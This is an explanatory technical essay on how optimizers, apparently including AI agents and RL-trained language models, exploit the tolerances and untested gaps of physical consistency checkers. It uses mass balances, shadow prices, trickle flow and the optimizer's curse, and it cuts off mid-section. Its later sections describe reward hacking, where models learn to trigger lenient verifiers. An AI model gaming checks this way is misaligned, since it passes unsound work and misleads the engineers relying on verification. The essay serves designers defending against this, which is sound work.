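# How optimizers use the tolerances and gaps of physical consistency checks

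## What a physical consistency checker tests, and why it needs a tolerance

A physical consistency checker is a program that accepts or rejects a proposed plant, device or material by testing its numbers against physical laws, such as the conservation of mass and energy. Such programs matter more now that AI agents draft engineering designs. *Engineering process plants as code in the age of agentic AI* (2026) calls verification the limiting step, because agents produce designs faster than people can check them. But a checker has to allow small errors, and it can't test every physical law. An optimizer, which is any process that searches many designs for the best score, may therefore select designs whose scores depend on the allowed errors or on violations of untested laws.

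Suppose a chemical plant runs steadily on 100 tonnes of feed a day, and an AI system submits a new operating plan that lists 71 t/day of product and 29.8 t/day of by-product. The outputs add up to 100.8 t/day, which is 0.8 t/day more than the feed. No real plant can do this, but a checker that allows an error of 1% of the feed, or 1 t/day, accepts the plan.

The *proposal* is the plan and the numbers that describe it. A *balance* is an accounting equation that a conservation law imposes, in this case that mass out minus mass in equals zero. The *residual* is the signed amount by which the proposal fails to satisfy the balance. Here it is +0.8 t/day, where a plus means that matter is created and a minus that it is destroyed. The *tolerance* is the largest residual that the checker accepts in either direction, here 1 t/day. *Coverage* is which laws the checker tests and where in the design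 it tests them. A checker that only adds up the plant's three flows covers only total mass, so it would accept the same figures even if the feed were sand and the product gold.

### The laws behind the tests

Tamhane and Mah (1985), in *Data Reconciliation and Gross Error Detection in Chemical Process Networks*, write the steady-state balance for each chemical component at each unit of a plant as

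input − output + generation − depletion = 0,

where the two middle terms stand for what reactions make and use up. Over all components together those two terms cancel, and what remains is the total-mass balance, mass out − mass in = 0.

Reactions rearrange atoms without creating or destroying any, so the mass of each chemical element must balance separately. Döppel, Bracconi and Maestri (2026), in *Physically Consistent Neural Network Surrogates of Catalytic Reactors with Detailed Surface Kinetics*, write this as F·ω = F·ω₀, where ω₀ and ω list the mass fractions of the compounds at the reactor's inlet and further along, and the matrix F converts amounts of compounds into amounts of elements. Checking each element catches errors that checking total mass misses. For example, a proposal might turn 44 t of carbon dioxide and 8 t of hydrogen into 20 t of methane and 32 t of water. The total mass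 is 52 t both before and after, but the methane contains 15 t of carbon and the carbon dioxide contained only 12 t.

The energy balance is H(out) − H(in) = Q − W, so the energy that the streams carry rises by the heat supplied minus the work extracted. The second law of thermodynamics adds an inequality, S(out) − S(in) − Σ Q/T ≥ 0, where S is the entropy that the streams carry and each Q is heat that enters at absolute temperature T. A device that draws 100 kW of heat at 20 °C and delivers 100 kW at 80 °C, with no electricity, has an energy residual of exactly zero but fails the entropy test, because the left-hand side of the inequality is about −0.06 kW/K. Only values below zero violate the second law, so its tolerance applies only on that side.

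Checkers of this kind already exist. *ChemE-as-Code* (Schweidtmann, 2026) describes an open-source platform on which AI agents develop plant designs and 466 automated rules test the designs. Some of these rules require every mass balance to close within its tolerance. *A Judge Agent Closes the Reliability Gap in AI-Generated Scientific Simulation* (2026) describes an agent that checks conservation residuals, the entropy inequality and physical bounds in finished simulations.

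The number of rules and a clean report don't show how much a checker covers. In Schweidtmann's demonstration, agents designed an ammonia plant that ended with no error-level findings. But the main furnace's heat duty was 68,616 kW on its datasheet and 69,829 kW on the flowsheet, which had changed later, and no rule compared the two. *Reliability by Architecture* (Taverniers, Darve and Tchelepi, 2026) reports a larger miss in an agent workflow that simulates underground storage of carbon dioxide. The request was to inject 2 kg/s for 1,460 days and then stop. The generated inputs specified 5 or 10 kg/s and no stop, but the mass balance still passed because the stored carbon dioxide matched what the simulation had injected. A balance checks only whether the numbers in a proposal agree with one another. Taverniers and colleagues added a separate test of whether those numbers match the request.

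### Where honest residuals come from

A tolerance of zero would reject nearly everything, including sound work. If each of the plant's three flows is rounded to the nearest 0.1 t/day, rounding alone can make a perfect proposal miss the balance by up to 0.15 t/day. Instrument errors, calculations that stop early and approximate data on the materials cause larger residuals.

Instrument error is the oldest of these problems and mainly affects plants that are already running. Tamhane and Mah treat each reading as a true value plus an error. Most errors are small and random, but a few are gross errors, caused for example by a miscalibrated meter or an unsuspected leak. Engineers adjust the readings by weighted least squares until the balances close, and test whether the imbalances or adjustments are larger than random error would explain. If each flow meter in the example plant has a standard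 error of 1%, the standard error of the imbalance is about 1.26 t/day, and an imbalance of 0.8 t/day or more would occur on roughly half of all days even with nothing wrong.

A single balance can miss gross measurement errors, as one of the worked examples in Tamhane and Mah shows. Four measured streams meet at one unit, and the outflow exceeds the inflow by 2.6%, a difference that the stated accuracy of the meters can explain. Separate tests on the three component balances also find no gross errors. A test that combines all three does indicate gross errors, probably in two of the streams. The separate tests missed them because the two errors nearly cancel.

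A simulated proposal, unlike a set of meter readings, may describe a plant that could not exist. Readings come from a real plant that obeys the balance, and a flow meter's errors don't depend on how profitable the plant looks. A proposal's residual comes from a calculation, or from whatever process wrote the numbers, and that process may have been optimized to improve a score. Meter errors still enter proposals through measured inputs such as the feed composition, but meter statistics are of little use for judging the rest of the residual. A simulation can also close its balances without being realistic. *OperAItor* (2026), which tests AI agents on a simulated chemical process, checks the simulator's material and component balances and presents them as support for its numerical consistency, not for its fidelity to an industrial plant.

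For simulated proposals, unfinished convergence is the more direct source. Many plants send unreacted material back to the start, which makes the calculation circular. The simulator guesses the returning stream, calculates the rest of the plant, compares the result with the guess, and repeats until the two are close enough. AspenTech's *Aspen Plus User Guide* (1999), the manual for version 10.1 of the commercial simulator, gives a default tolerance of 0.001 for the relative difference between them. By default, the program also skipped this test for any component with a mole fraction below 0.00001 in the stream, which left a small gap in the test's coverage.

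The leftover difference can show up as missing or surplus mass. In *Loose Tear Tolerance Warning*, a question on a chemical engineering forum, sherifwahid (2018) quotes an Aspen Plus message saying that one block of a methanol and ammonia simulation was out of mass balance because the recycle tolerance was loose. Nobody had tried to gain from the imbalance. *Convergence*, a documentation page for the open-source simulator BioSTEAM, shows a water loop that stopped with a 9.1% error in its recycle stream. The default rule accepts an error that meets either a relative limit of 1% or an absolute limit, and the stream was so small that its error met the absolute limit. With much tighter limits, the error almost disappeared and the liquid product rose by about 0.9%.

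A checker should not require more precision than the simulator provides. The checker is in effect another outer loop around the simulator, and Ansys' *Tearing algorithm* says an outer loop's tolerance should generally be larger than the tolerances of the solver inside it.

The third source is the data on the materials. The energy of a stream, or the share of it that turns to liquid, is calculated from fitted models of how substances behave, and different models give different results. If the proposer uses one model and the checker recalculates with another, the difference appears in the energy residual. BioSTEAM runs the same nitrogen liquefier under three sets of assumptions. When the simulation ignores an energy correction that matters at high pressure, it produces no liquid. With the correction it produces 26.6 kmol/h, and with a more rigorous method for the heat capacities it produces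 29 kmol/h. The run that produces no liquid has the least accurate physics of the three, yet its mass balance closes. The most rigorous run stops with a recycle error of 0.52%, and its printed flows show about half a percent more nitrogen leaving the plant than entering it. This is the same kind of violation as in the running example and nearly as large relative to the feed, although no one introduced it to exploit the checker.

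### How a solver writes a tolerance

Tolerances exist even where there are no meters and no uncertain materials. Optimization solvers, the programs that find the best values allowed by a set of constraints, work in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a limited number of digits. Two sums that should agree may differ in the last few. JuMP's *Tolerances and numerical issues*, a tutorial for an optimization language, explains that a solver therefore replaces the constraint 2x = 1 by

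|2x − 1| ≤ ε,

where ε is typically around 10⁻⁸. Any x between 0.499999995 and 0.500000005 then counts as a solution. The tutorial also poses a problem with no solution: x must be at least zero and must equal −10⁻⁸. HiGHS, an open-source solver, returns x = 0 at its default tolerance of 10⁻⁷, and recognizes the contradiction only when the user lowers the tolerance to 10⁻¹⁰.

A tolerance can be too tight. AIMMS's *Feasibility*, a page on the settings of the commercial solver Gurobi, gives a default of 10⁻⁶ and a permitted range from 10⁻⁹ to 0.01, and warns that too low a value can lead the solver to declare a solvable problem infeasible. A tighter tolerance can also take longer to meet. On one problem in the JuMP tutorial, the solver SCS stops after 75 iterations at its default tolerance of 10⁻⁴ and needs 400 at 10⁻⁶. The tighter run gets the correct answer, 0.848. The looser run reports success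 with an answer of 0.00003, although no constraint is off by more than about 0.00005, so a small residual does not guarantee a small error in the quantity of interest.

| Program | What the tolerance limits | Default | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiGHS | violation of a constraint | 10⁻⁷ | JuMP |
| Gurobi | violation of a constraint or bound | 10⁻⁶ | AIMMS |
| SCS | violation of a constraint | 10⁻⁴ | JuMP |
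| Aspen Plus 10.1 (1999) | relative mismatch in a recycle stream | 10⁻³ | AspenTech |
| BioSTEAM | relative mismatch in a recycle flow | 10⁻² | BioSTEAM |

The 1% tolerance in the running example is 100,000 times looser than the HiGHS default. The solver's tolerance has to cover little more than rounding, while the checker's also has to cover errors from the recycle loop and the property data. Even so, 1% is fairly generous. *Software Use in Process Design*, a textbook chapter, calls 0.1% quite reasonable for the mass balance of a single unit such as a heat exchanger.

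A tolerance also means little without its units and reference quantity. One percent of the 100 t/day feed is 1 t/day. If the checker applies that allowance to an impurity that enters at 0.1 t/day, the impurity can leave at 1.1 t/day, eleven times the amount that entered, and still pass. One percent of the impurity's own flow would be 0.001 t/day, which may be too small for the simulator to resolve.

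### False rejections and missed exploits

A checker can accept an unsound proposal or reject a sound one. Suppose a second proposal for the plant lists 66 t/day of product and 32.7 t/day of by-product. The design would work, but its recycle calculation stopped early, leaving a residual of −1.3 t/day, so the checker rejects it. Rejecting a physically sound proposal is called a *false rejection*.

The first proposal may illustrate the opposite mistake. With 29.8 t/day of by-product, 100 t/day of feed leaves only 70.2 t/day for the product. If the proposal beats its rivals because it lists 71 t/day, its score depends on 0.8 t/day of matter that does not exist. Such a proposal, if accepted, is an *exploit*, whether or not anything aimed for the violation, and the checker's error in accepting it is a *missed exploit*. The residual alone cannot show whether the proposal is an exploit, because an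 unfinished recycle calculation could produce the same +0.8 t/day.

A wider tolerance causes fewer false rejections but leaves more room for exploits. The right width depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is and on how much the score improves with each extra tonne of permitted imbalance (the "shadow price" in optimization theory). Published error rates are scarce. *A Judge Agent Closes the Reliability Gap in AI-Generated Scientific Simulation* reports one persistent false positive in 72 on its prospective benchmark. There, a flag leads to expert review or a refined calculation, which is milder than outright rejection.

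A checker probably rejects sound proposals more often when they are unusual. Unusual proposals tend to have larger residuals even when they are physically sound, because they take the calculation to conditions for which nobody has tuned or tested it. Even a familiar process like ammonia synthesis can reach such conditions. In the ammonia design that Schweidtmann describes, the platform recommended particular property models for the high-pressure synthesis loop, but the simulation could not run them, so the agents substituted a standard one. The platform later reported that the mixtures in the loop were outside the method's benchmarked range.

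In a related case, Döppel and colleagues trained a neural network to stand in for a slow reactor simulation, using data from seven temperatures between 550 and 850 K. Its test loss, a measure of prediction error, was 0.0024 on new conditions inside that range and 0.40, more than 160 times as high, on conditions up to 50 K outside it. The predictions also violated the atom balance by up to 10%. It is reasonable to infer that the atom-balance residuals grew along with the prediction errors, but Döppel and colleagues do not break down the 10% by temperature.

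The pattern depends on how the proposer got its numbers. The same experiment included a version of the network that shifts every prediction to the nearest composition that conserves atoms. Its atom residual is zero everywhere, but outside the training range its test loss was 70 times the uncorrected network's, and it predicted negative amounts of some substance for 42% of the test conditions. A checker that tests only the atom balance would accept all of those predictions, yet reject a sound new process whose ordinary simulation balanced atoms only to within 1.2%.

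## Why an optimizer has a reason to use up the tolerance

The checker in the running example treats a residual of +0.9 t/day exactly like a residual of zero, because both lie inside its tolerance of 1 t/day. The score doesn't treat them alike if the extra 0.9 t/day appears in the plan as product for sale. An optimizer that ranks accepted plans by score therefore has a reason to prefer the plan with the larger residual. The argument rests on four premises:

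1. The score rises with the violation.
2. The optimizer can vary the residual.
3. Nothing charges for a residual inside the tolerance.
4. The search is fine enough to find the gain.

If all four hold, the best accepted proposal lies at the edge of the tolerance. Suppose an accepted plan has a residual of +0.6 t/day. Since the optimizer can vary the residual, it could also reach an otherwise identical plan with a residual of +0.7 t/day, which scores higher, passes the checker and incurs no penalty. The plan at +0.6 is therefore not the best. The same reasoning rules out every residual short of +1 t/day, and a fine enough search will find the plan at the edge. The optimizer needs only scores and the checker's verdicts to do this, not an understanding of mass balance.

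### What the tolerance is worth

The theory of constrained optimization gives the size of the gain. Let V(ε) be the best score among all proposals whose residual is at most ε. For small ε,

V(ε) ≈ V(0) + λε,

where λ is the *shadow price*, the gain in the best attainable score per unit of loosening. Mathematicians also call it a Lagrange multiplier.

Suppose the plant's product sells for $1,000 per tonne and its by-product for nothing. A plan whose mass balances exactly can then list up to 70.2 t/day of product. Each tonne of permitted imbalance raises that limit by one tonne, so λ is $1,000 per tonne and the 1 t/day tolerance is worth about $1,000 a day in listed sales of product that does not exist. The plan that lists 71 t/day gains $800 of this, and a plan that used the whole tolerance would list 71.2 t/day. The full $1,000 is only about 1.4% of the $70,200 in daily sales from the balanced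 plan. But an optimizer chooses by the differences between designs, so if the best designs that conserve mass are within a few hundred dollars a day of one another, the tolerance can decide which design wins.

The profitable edge of the tolerance can also be the negative one. If the plant paid to dispose of its by-product, and the proposer could change only the by-product figure, omitting a tonne of waste a day would raise the plan's calculated profit, and the residual would move toward −1 t/day.

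A real checker tests several balances at once. Bertsekas (2004), in *Lagrange Multipliers with Optimal Sensitivity Properties in Constrained Optimization*, proves a bound for that case:

f(x*) − f(x) ≤ ‖μ‖ · ‖g⁺(x)‖ + a remainder.

Here f is the function to minimize, x* is a locally best solution that satisfies every constraint, and x is a nearby solution that violates some of them. The list g⁺(x) contains the sizes of the violations, μ is the list of shadow prices (the one with the smallest Euclidean length, if several qualify), and the bars denote Euclidean length. The remainder shrinks faster than the distance between x and x*. Under a further condition on the geometry of the problem, some violating solutions come arbitrarily close to this bound, and their violations are proportional to the shadow prices. An optimizer limited to a fixed total violation therefore gains most by mainly violating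 the constraints with high shadow prices. When each balance has its own tolerance, the optimizer can use all of them, and the gain is roughly the sum of each shadow price times its tolerance.

Measuring the gain from each tolerance separately can miss the gain from using them together. In one of Bertsekas's examples, loosening either of two constraints alone gains nothing, but loosening both by the same small amount ε improves the objective by ε.

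The formula is also only a local estimate. The lecture text *Lagrangian Methods for Constrained Optimization* shows that in convex problems the curve of best values lies on one side of its tangent, so λε is an upper limit on the gain at any tolerance. (A problem is convex, roughly, when a blend of two acceptable designs is also acceptable and costs no more than the same blend of their costs.) Many engineering problems aren't convex, and in those the gain can exceed λε. For example, if a customer buys the plant's product only in lots of at least 71 t/day, a plan with no invented product may sell nothing, while adding 0.8 t/day of invented product would secure the whole contract.

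### A refinery problem that fits the formula

*Problem Definitions and Evaluation Criteria for the CEC 2006 Special Session* (Liang, Runarsson and colleagues, 2006) sets 24 test problems for search algorithms, with rules that allow an equation to be off by up to 0.0001. It lists the best known solution under those rules. One problem is to minimize x₁² + (x₂ − 1)² subject to x₂ = x₁². The exact minimum is 0.75 and the shadow price is 1, so the formula predicts 0.7499, which matches the listed value. For another problem, the formula predicts 1.0005 and the listed value is 1.0005001. The small excess is possible because that problem is not convex.

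In a third problem, which is closer to a chemical plant, a refinery mixes two crude oils in a shared tank and blends the mixture with a third crude into two products, each with a sulfur limit. The numbers match those of Haverly's pooling problem, a standard test case whose prices, sulfur contents and balances appear in GAMS's *haverly.gms*. The best exact profit is 400. MINLPLib's *Instance haverly* records a solution that reaches it with no violation, and three solvers give 400 as the upper bound for exact solutions. Liang and colleagues list a profit of 400.0551, which is 0.0551 above that bound.

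The extra 0.0551 comes entirely from the tolerance. Calculating the four balances from the listed solution (whose last two entries, 200 and 0.01000001, run together in print) shows that each is off by the full 0.0001 allowed, in the direction that improves the objective.

| Balance | What the violation does | Shadow price | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass in the shared tank | 0.0001 of crude appears | 21 | 0.0021 |
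| Sulfur in the shared tank | 0.0001 of sulfur vanishes | 500 | 0.0500 |
| Mass of product X | 0.0001 of product appears | 9 | 0.0009 |
| Mass of product Y | 0.0001 of product appears | 21 | 0.0021 |

The gains add up to 0.0551, as the formula predicts. About nine tenths of that comes from the sulfur balance. Each unit of missing sulfur lets the refinery replace 50 units of a clean crude that costs 16 per unit with a dirtier one that costs 6. So the same tolerance of 0.0001 is worth more than 50 times as much on sulfur as on product X. A designer who gives every balance the same allowance may not notice that nearly all of the incentive comes from one of them.

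These figures show where the best accepted solution lies, but not how often a search reaches it, because Liang and colleagues list only the best solution they know of.

### Cases where a premise fails

Each premise can fail, and then the conclusion no longer follows.

*The violation may be worth nothing.* Suppose the plant's only customer takes at most 65 t/day. A plan without the violation can already supply that much, so an invented tonne earns nothing and the shadow price is zero. This is less common than it looks, because an optimizer may find another use for the tonne. In the refinery problem, sales of product Y are already at their cap of 200, but the invented product still raises profit because the refinery can buy less crude. The plant's optimizer could do the same if it also chose how much feed to buy.

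An optimizer has no reason to use the tolerance if the score deducts more for each tonne of residual than the shadow price, which here is the $1,000 that an invented tonne earns. If the deduction is $1,500 a tonne, the best plan has no residual. A deduction of $400 would leave the best plan at the edge of the tolerance, still gaining $600 a day.

*The simulator may enforce the balance exactly.* Suppose the proposer submits only temperatures, pressures and the feed rate, and the simulator calculates the product as feed minus by-product. The residual is then always zero, apart from rounding, and a wider tolerance changes nothing. Gurobi's *Tolerances and User-Scaling* describes a small-scale version of this in presolve, the simplification a solver does before the main calculation. When presolve fixes a variable at one of its bounds, it in effect sets that variable's tolerance to zero, so the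 solver can no longer move the variable slightly past the bound.

Enforcing a balance exactly guarantees only that balance. The corrected neural network of Döppel and colleagues conserved atoms perfectly but still predicted negative amounts of some substances. Most plant simulators close a recycle loop only approximately, so an optimizer that can't set the residual directly can still choose a design for which the calculation happens to stop with a profitable error, even if the search isn't designed to find errors.

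*The search may be too coarse.* Suppose the optimizer tries product rates only in steps of 5 t/day, at 65, 70 and 75. The limit is 70.2 without the tolerance and 71.2 with it, so the best accepted rate is 70 either way. If the steps were at 66, 71 and 76 instead, the tolerance would allow the plan at 71 and raise sales by $5,000 a day over the plan at 66. One in five possible placements of the steps has this effect, so in this simple case a coarse search makes the gain rarer and larger but leaves the average at $1,000 a day.

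With many variables, a crude search may not find anything to exploit. Liang and colleagues estimate the feasible share of each problem's search space, and it rounds to 0.0000% for all 11 problems that contain equations. Random sampling would hardly ever produce an acceptable solution to such a problem, and even less often one that improves its score by using up the tolerance. For one problem with 14 equations, they knew of no feasible solution. Better optimizers remove this protection, even though the designer's score and penalty stay the same.

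### Trickle flow

In the plant, a tolerance of 1% of the feed produces a gain of about 1% of sales. A far smaller tolerance can have a much larger effect when the model multiplies it by a large number. The best-known example comes from mixed-integer programming, a kind of optimization in which some variables must be whole numbers. Engineers use these variables for on/off decisions, such as whether a valve is open.

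Let y be the flow through a valve, and let b be 1 if the valve is open and 0 if it is closed. The model links them by

y ≤ M·b,

where M is a number larger than any flow the plant could need. With b = 1 the limit is so high that it has no effect, and with b = 0 no flow can pass. To allow for rounding, however, a solver counts b as a whole number if it comes close enough to one, by default within 0.00001 in Gurobi. If M is 1,000,000, then b = 0.00001 counts as closed and the constraint allows a flow of

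1,000,000 × 0.00001 = 10 units.

Gurobi's page on the solver setting *IntegralityFocus* calls this a trickle flow. Its size follows from the sensitivity formula. If a unit of flow is worth $1, loosening b by a whole unit is worth $1,000,000. At that shadow price, a tolerance of 0.00001 is worth $10.

A fixed charge gives the optimizer a stronger reason to use up the tolerance. Suppose opening the valve costs $50,000, entered in the model as 50,000·b. At b = 0.00001, the charge is 50 cents and the plan can include 10 units of flow. A larger M allows more flow at the same b. The blog post *Big M and Integrality Tolerance* (2018) describes a model with M at 10,000,000,000, where a closed warehouse can ship 10,000 units at b = 0.000001.

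A mass balance would not detect a trickle flow, because the 10 units that leave one vessel arrive in the next and the residual is zero on both sides of the valve. The violation is in the valve's setting, b, and appears only when someone rounds b to 0 and tests the constraint again. JuMP does this for a flow of 1 unit with b = 0.000001, and the largest violation rises from 0.000001 before rounding to 1 after.

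Modellers have several defences, but none is complete. The most direct is to make M smaller. According to Gurobi's documentation, if the flow can never exceed 1,000 units, setting M to 1,000 limits the leak to 0.01. Setting the tolerance on b to zero is riskier. *Big M and Integrality Tolerance* warns that rounding errors may then lead the solver to miss the best solution or to report that a solvable problem has none. However, ILOG's *Slightly Infeasible Integer Variables* (2003), from a manual for the commercial solver CPLEX, reports that a zero tolerance works in many models, though rounding can make it unattainable. Gurobi also offers an option that makes the solver look for solutions that remain nearly valid after rounding. According to Gurobi, this makes trickle flows rarer and smaller but doesn't always prevent them.

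Trickle flow also happens in practice, though not necessarily at the limit. In *Unexpected rouding errors*, a question on Gurobi's user forum, Holzhauser (2015) describes a large model with M at about 4,520. With that M, the default tolerance allows up to 0.045 units past a closed switch. The leaks he lists are between 0.017 and 0.023, or 37% to 51% of that limit. The solver turned the switch on for values between 0.026 and 0.033, although they were also under the limit. He doesn't describe the model's objective, so his figures can't show whether a larger leak would have improved it.

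### The grey-zone objection

One objection to the whole argument, which Holzhauser's figures fit, is that a solver's tolerance is not extra room for it to use. ChristianW (2018), in *Hidden feasibilityTol during solve, more strict than default?*, asked why his version of Gurobi rejected models whose constraints conflicted only in the seventh or eighth decimal place, well inside the tolerance of 0.000001. A colleague's older version had solved what appeared to be the same models. Tobias Achterberg, a Gurobi developer, replied that the tolerance defines a grey zone, which is not the same as adding 0.000001 to the limit in every constraint. The solver should accept every exactly valid solution and reject every solution that violates a constraint by more than the tolerance. It may accept or reject solutions in between. Gurobi adds that the solver "will not explicitly search for such solutions".

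The outcome can be arbitrary, as an example from the same documentation shows. The problem requires x + 100,000,000·y = −1, with neither x nor y below zero, which is impossible. The solver may arrive at x = −1 and y = 0, which is clearly invalid, or at x = 0 and y = −0.00000001, which is within the tolerance. Different algorithms can stop at different points, so one may report a solution while another reports that none exists.

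The objection is correct for solvers that work toward the constraints as the user wrote them and use the tolerance only to check a candidate they have already calculated. Any remaining violation is mostly a by-product of the arithmetic, so there is no particular reason to expect it to reach the limit of the tolerance in the direction that improves the objective.

A violation well within the tolerance can still be harmful. In JuMP's tutorial, the solver SCS returned a badly wrong answer that used only half of the tolerance.

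Other programs do treat the tolerance as extra room. Ipopt, an open-source solver for nonlinear problems, slightly widens the user's bounds before it starts, with a default relaxation factor of 10⁻⁸. By default, it doesn't move the final answer back inside the original bounds, and the violation it reports at the end doesn't count any overshoot of those bounds. The rules of Liang and colleagues also make the allowance part of the problem, and in their refinery solution every balance is at the limit of its allowance.

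A checker that filters finished proposals is closer to those rules than to Gurobi's grey zone. It accepts every residual up to 1 t/day and rejects every larger one, so an optimizer that learns from its results faces a limit at +1 t/day, not at zero. How much of the tolerance the optimizer uses depends largely on how it builds its proposals. An optimizer whose solver holds the mass balance to within 0.000001 will leave nearly all of the tolerance unused. A language model that writes flow rates into a table has no such built-in constraint, and neither does an evolutionary search that keeps whatever passes.

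So the four premises establish only that an optimizer has an incentive to use up the tolerance. If a violation within the tolerance raises the score and nothing penalizes it, some accepted proposals score higher than every sound one, by roughly λε. This holds for any search program. Where a particular search ends up depends on how it handles the tolerance and how long it runs, and can only be determined by measurement.

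An engineer can estimate the incentive without examining any proposals, by solving the same problem at two tolerances and comparing the best scores. In the plant, halving the tolerance from 1 to 0.5 t/day should lower the best score by about $500 a day. If the best score doesn't change, either the violation doesn't improve it or the search has missed a gain that a stronger optimizer might find.

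## How selection favours errors that nobody aimed at

An optimizer can end up with residuals that raise its score even if it has no control over them. Suppose it drafts 1,000 operating plans for the plant, and in each one the recycle calculation stops a little early and leaves a random residual, as often negative as positive. A positive residual adds product to the plan and raises its score, so the plan with the highest score probably has a positive residual, even though nobody adjusted the plan to gain from it.

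### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. In their simplest example, three options are all worth zero, and an analyst estimates each with a random error whose standard deviation is 1. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so an analyst who picks that option should expect to be disappointed by that amount.

Real differences between the options reduce the disappointment, though less than Smith and Winkler first reported. Their *Correction to “The Optimizer’s Curse”* (2007) gives an average disappointment of 0.54 when the true values are one standard deviation apart, compared with 0.22 in the original paper. The analyst picks the best option 73% of the time in that case, so estimates can be inflated even when the choice is usually right.

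The effect grows with the number of options, but slowly. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, a paper on the extremes of normal samples, approximates the expected largest of n draws from a standard normal distribution as

(0.2069 · ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴.

This gives 0.85 for three draws, 2.04 for 30 and 3.24 for 1,000.

### The best of 1,000 plans

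Now let the plans differ in true merit as well. Each plan's score is its merit plus an error, both are normal and independent, and their standard deviations are 1 and 0.5. The variances add up to 1.25, so the scores have a standard deviation of about 1.118. The best of 1,000 plans then leads the average plan by

3.24 × 1.118 ≈ 3.62.

In this model, the expected lead divides between merit and error in proportion to their variances. Error contributes 0.25 out of a total variance of 1.25, so one fifth of the lead, about 0.72, is error and the other 2.90 is merit. Choosing by merit alone would have given 3.24, so the errors also lower the expected merit of the chosen plan by 0.34, because they can cause the wrong plan to be chosen.

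If one unit of score is worth $2,000 a day in the plant, the error's standard deviation is $1,000 a day, the value of a 1 t/day residual. The winning plan seems to beat the average plan by about $7,250 a day, but about $1,450 of that comes from product that doesn't exist.

The same formula appears in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), which studies AI systems that test changes to themselves and keep the best. It also shows that an acceptance rule can cause the problem even when there is only one candidate. Suppose a change to the plant actually loses $500 a day, the measurement error has a standard deviation of $500, and the engineers adopt the change only if it appears to make money. They adopt it about 16% of the time, and in those cases the error averages about $760.

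An optimizer selects less strongly for error when its ranking of plans is only loosely related to the residual. The winner's expected error, in standard deviations, is 3.24 times the correlation between the ranking and the error, so a correlation of 0.05 gives an expected error of only 0.16. *The random analyst* (2026) proves that a large enough search can amplify even a correlation that shrinks toward zero, but the number of independent candidates has to grow extremely fast.

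### What the tolerance cuts off

If the checker rejects every plan with a residual above 1 t/day in either direction, about 32% of the plans fail and no winner can gain more than $1,000 a day from its residual. The winners' residuals still tend to be on the profitable side, as the following calculation for the same model shows.

| Plans drafted | Winner's average residual, no checker | Winner's average residual, with checker | Winners with residuals between +0.8 and +1 t/day |
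|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | +0.69 t/day | +0.19 t/day | 13% |
| 1,000 | +1.45 t/day | +0.41 t/day | 22% |
| 1,000,000 | +2.18 t/day | +0.55 t/day | 32% |

Only about 8% of all accepted plans have residuals between +0.8 and +1 t/day, but the winners cluster there because plans with higher scores tend to have larger positive errors. Without a checker, the errors of plans with a given score follow a bell curve centred on one fifth of that score. The tolerance cuts this curve off at 0.5 units, or +1 t/day. For any score above 2.5 units, the centre lies beyond the cutoff, so the curve is still rising when it reaches the limit, and the winner's most likely residual is +1 t/day.

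Luck alone uses up a tolerance slowly, however. Going from 1,000 plans to a million raises the average residual only from 0.41 to 0.55 t/day, and in this model an average of 0.9 would take more than 10¹⁰⁰ plans. An optimizer that can vary the residual, as in the shadow-price argument, goes straight to the edge of the tolerance. A search that works in rounds falls between the two. If each round starts from the last winner and the new plans inherit its residual, small lucky gains can accumulate even though no step is designed to produce them.

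The checker also improves the choice of plan. With 1,000 plans, it raises the winner's real lead over the average plan from about $5,800 to $6,070 a day, even though it discards nearly a third of the candidates. This improvement depends on good plans having no larger residuals than bad ones, which may not be true of unusual designs. Even without that assumption, the winner's true profit is at most $2,000 a day below that of any other accepted plan, because the residuals can overstate the winner's profit by at most $1,000 and understate the other plan's by at most $1,000.

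Cutting off large errors matters more when they are common. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) shows that when merit is normal and the independent error is either normal or confined to a small range, selecting for a higher score always raises expected merit. If the errors are thick-tailed, meaning that extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve, the top score may belong to a mediocre plan with a huge error. *On Goodhart’s law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that the damage depends strongly on the tail of the error distribution.

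Small trials may not show which kind of error is present. According to *Whether or Where?* (2026), two kinds of error can give nearly the same results up to a certain number of candidates, but with more candidates the results eventually differ by the entire benefit of selection. A tolerance rules out large errors in the balance it tests, but not errors that the checker doesn't measure.

### Random errors and one-sided leniency

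So far the checker has measured every residual correctly. Real checkers make mistakes, and an optimizer can learn to exploit some kinds but not others. If a checker wrongly accepts one in twenty over-limit plans at random, such a plan may still win by chance, but no feature of a plan makes the mistake more likely. But if the checker always misses surplus mass in one type of recycle loop, an optimizer that learns from its results can propose that loop every time.

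An ordinary tolerance is closer to the second case than it looks. It allows missing mass and surplus mass equally, but only the surplus earns money in the plant.

Most of the evidence on this distinction comes from reinforcement learning on language models, in which a program scores a model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more common. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of mistakes by such programs and concludes that random errors mostly slow learning, while wrong acceptances that the model can learn to trigger can stop its progress or reverse it. In one study it cites, a model scored 72.02% on a mathematics test after training with the verdicts flipped on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.85% after training with correct verdicts. Another model in that study collapsed at 30%, so the effect of random errors isn't always this mild.

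Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested something very like a tolerance. Their models learned to solve sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, and one version of the checker accepted wrong answers within a fixed relative error. By about step 50, it was accepting almost every wrong answer the model gave. Greater accuracy then earned little extra reward, and the model's true performance levelled off below that of a model trained with an exact checker. The overall error rate was a poor guide to the damage, because a checker whose errors were asymmetric around the right answer could make performance collapse even where its symmetric counterpart accepted more wrong answers and caused only a plateau. Unlike in the plant, however, these rewards were all-or-nothing, so a larger error earned no more than a small one.

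Lenient tests don't always do harm either. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) examines program tests that naturally let some wrong programs through. It reports that the leak raised the training reward by 8.37 points but left accuracy on held-out problems almost unchanged.

### An experiment with an exact answer key

These studies could check only final answers. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task in which they could also calculate exactly how good the model's stated reasons were. The task concerns rules that allow or block an AI agent's actions, not physics. Each rule set, or gate, uses ten features of a request, such as the user's role and the target domain. The model receives the request, the rules and the decision, and explains the decision in two to four sentences.

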